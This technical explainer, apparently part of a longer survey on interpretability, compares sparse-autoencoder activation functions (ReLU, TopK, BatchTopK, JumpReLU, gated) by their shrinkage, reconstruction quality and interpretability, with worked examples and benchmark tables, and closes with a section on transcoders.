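loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error doesn't favour a unit that fires for several equally common features over one that fires for a single feature. The two have equal error, so the L1 penalty favours the single-feature unit. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, are equally common and never occur together, and only one unit is available. If the unit fires for both, its best output is the vector halfway between them, which requires an activation of 0.71 each time. If it fires only for A, its activation is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the penalty is lower.

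The pressure for sparsity can also distort features, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues explain in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Every pig is a mammal, so separate units for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on text about pigs. An autoencoder can use one fewer active unit on that text by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. This is called feature absorption, and it can cause a unit for words starting with S to miss 5 per cent of them for no apparent reason.

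### One vector through four functions

The table shows the output of five units for one input. The first three features are present, at strengths of 4, 2.5 and 1.5, while the 0.3 is interference. The directions are perpendicular. The last column gives the squared error relative to the three features that are present.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
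| Pre-activation | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1 | |
| ReLU, no penalty | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| ReLU, L1 penalty with λ = 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU alone does not remove the interference. Adding an L1 penalty removes it but also lowers every real value, an effect known as shrinkage. For a feature of strength z, the value f that minimises (z − f)² + λf is z − λ/2, so with λ = 1 every active unit loses 0.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature of strength 1 that is reconstructed as 0.5.

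TopK needs no penalty, because it limits the number of active units directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested for shrinkage by keeping the same units active and adjusting their values to minimise the error. The values in ReLU autoencoders tended to rise, while those in TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. But TopK uses the same number of units on every input. In the table, it discards a real feature because k is too small. On an input with one real feature at 3 and interference at 0.6, it would keep the interference as well as the feature.

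Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the largest values across a batch of inputs. For a batch of the two inputs above, with an average of two units each, the method keeps the four largest values (4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5), so the first input gets three units and the second gets one. In a trained autoencoder, the number of units per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this keeps the result for one input from depending on the others. The threshold is the smallest positive value kept in a batch, averaged over several batches.

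JumpReLU uses a threshold during training too. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, describes how each unit learns its own threshold, θ. If unit 4 detected a feature that usually activates weakly, its threshold might be 0.2, and JumpReLU would keep the 0.3 activation that BatchTopK discards.

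The penalty for JumpReLU is λ times the number of active units, whatever their values. Dropping a feature of strength z adds z² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λ, so in this simple case the best threshold is √λ. The threshold θ is hard to learn because a tiny change in it usually leaves the loss on any one input unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this by estimating how the average loss changes. Their estimate uses only inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold, since a small change in θ could switch the unit on or off only for those inputs.

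*AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU from an L1 penalty, and TopK and JumpReLU from a penalty on the number of active units, and offers this as the reason they outperform ReLU. But correcting the shrunken values isn't enough to close the gap. When the researchers who developed gated autoencoders rescaled and shifted the values in a trained ReLU autoencoder, they removed the shrinkage but gained only a small part of the improvement. The L1 penalty evidently also leads training to worse directions. (A gated autoencoder uses one calculation to choose the active units and another to set their values. With shared weights, it is equivalent to JumpReLU, but it has a different training loss.)

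### How well do they rebuild the input?

ReLU clearly performs worse than TopK and JumpReLU. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports scores computed with the SAEBench tools for three sets of autoencoders, and the table shows some of the scores for the first set. The fourth column is the increase in the language model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

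| Function | Active units | Squared error | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 | 92.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 | 97.0% |
| ReLU | 224 | 1.98 | 0.259 | 96.5% |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 | 98.3% |
| JumpReLU | 626 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 99.9% |
| TopK | 640 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 99.9% |

ReLU with 224 active units still does slightly worse than TopK with 80. JumpReLU and TopK are almost equal in the last two rows, but those rows have far more active units than researchers normally use, and only about a quarter of all the units ever fired on the test text.

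The last column makes every function look better than it is. Replacing the vector with zeros increases the model's loss, and the column shows how much of that increase the autoencoder avoids. Zeros are so harmful that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4 that scored 98.2 per cent, but when GPT-4 used the reconstructed vectors, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

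The newer functions perform more similarly to one another. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on two language models and focused on those with about 65,000 units trained on Gemma 2 2B. With fewer than 100 active units, BatchTopK reconstructed the input best, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, gated autoencoders and ReLU. Between 100 and 500 active units, most differences nearly disappeared, though ReLU still did worse than the others.

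Whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK performs better depends on the model and the measure. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small at every level of sparsity they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error, but it preserved the model's predictions better only with 16 active units. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data with known features, found the two roughly equal.

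The choice between them may therefore depend mainly on convenience. With BatchTopK, researchers set the average number of active units directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the lack of this setting as a major drawback of JumpReLU, because reaching a particular number takes a lot of tuning. But *SynthSAEBench* adjusts the penalty automatically during training, so the drawback seems fixable. JumpReLU also doesn't require finding the largest values among many thousands of units.

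### Does the function make the units easier to interpret?

The activation function mainly affects how well the units rebuild the input, and better reconstruction does not necessarily make the units more meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit at a time could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each its own unit, but this would reveal nothing about the model's features.

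Human raters have found little difference between the functions. In the study of gated autoencoders, raters labelled 342 units from gated and ReLU autoencoders as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which type each came from. With these labels scored as 2, 1 and 0, the gated units averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.26.

In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 units from JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders and gave all three similar ratings. The raters saw examples from the full range of activations, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. However, with only 135 units per function, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points could be due to chance.

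The researchers also had a language model, Gemini Flash, explain 1,000 units from each of 154 autoencoders and predict their activations from the explanations. Average prediction scores differed slightly between activation functions, but scores varied much more among units with the same function. Units from an autoencoder with random weights scored much worse, so the test can detect at least large differences.

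TopK seems to make weak activations cleaner than ReLU does. Gao and colleagues used an improved version of *Neuron to Graph* to describe each unit by the token patterns that activate it. The descriptions of TopK units covered at least 1.5 times as large a share of the units' real activations as those of ReLU units, with at least 0.9 times the precision. This makes sense if ReLU units often fire faintly on unrelated text, as in the first ReLU row of the worked example. But the method captures only simple token patterns, and Gao and colleagues say that many activations of their TopK units, especially in GPT-4, were still not monosemantic enough.

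JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders also have more units that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated autoencoders do, and these units tend to be harder to interpret. In autoencoders with about 131,000 units, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06 per cent) fired this often, so they hardly affect average interpretability. They might matter more in practice, because each is active on so many tokens.

The broader SAEBench results suggest that other choices matter more than the activation function. ReLU was worse than all the alternatives at separating concepts on several tests, but with more than 200 active units, it was the best at representing a known concept with a single unit. The best autoencoder overall at detecting and separating concepts was a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. It has the same activation function as ordinary BatchTopK, and much of the improvement came from changing the loss so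 that smaller groups of units must also rebuild the input by themselves. It led on five of eight metrics, although it rebuilt the input less well than TopK and BatchTopK. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same pattern on synthetic data.

Results also depend on how many units are active. Fewer active units often made individual units easier to interpret, while more improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active units as a compromise. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active units learns incorrect features, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of activation functions at a single sparsity level.

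Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, reward monosemantic units directly. For each unit, they average the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that strongly activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds at 1 to two pictures of polar bears and at 0.5 to one of food. If the bear pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the food picture, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the unit stopped responding to food, its score would be 0.9.

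Adding this score to the training objective raised class purity for every combination of image model and autoencoder in the main comparison. Class purity is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class, and the largest increase was from 0.152 to 0.723. One unit had responded strongly to polar bears and ice and weakly to sports and food, but with the score added, it responded mostly to bears at all activation levels. The method needs a reliable measure of similarity, and these results are for images only.

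### The network still computes with its neurons

A sparse autoencoder's units describe the original network's activations, but even if every unit were monosemantic, the network would still compute with its own neurons and their activation function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each unit's direction usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher has to account for all of them to find out how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it.

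The effect can also change from one input to the next. If a feature adds 1 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron that would otherwise be at −2, the neuron still outputs 0. If the pre-activation would otherwise be 0.5, the output rises by 1. A connection between two features measured on one text may therefore be different on another. This is a disadvantage compared with making the model's own neurons monosemantic, which would let a researcher read the connections between meaningful units directly from the model's weights.

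Dunefsky and colleagues try to recover that advantage with a transcoder, a wide, sparse ReLU layer trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. The direct contribution of a feature in one transcoder to a feature in a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number calculated from the weights. In a blinded comparison of 50 features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features seemed interpretable, so transcoder features did not appear to be less interpretable. But the fixed connections describe the transcoder, which only approximates the original layer, so an explanation based on them could be wrong about the model wherever the two layers behave differently.
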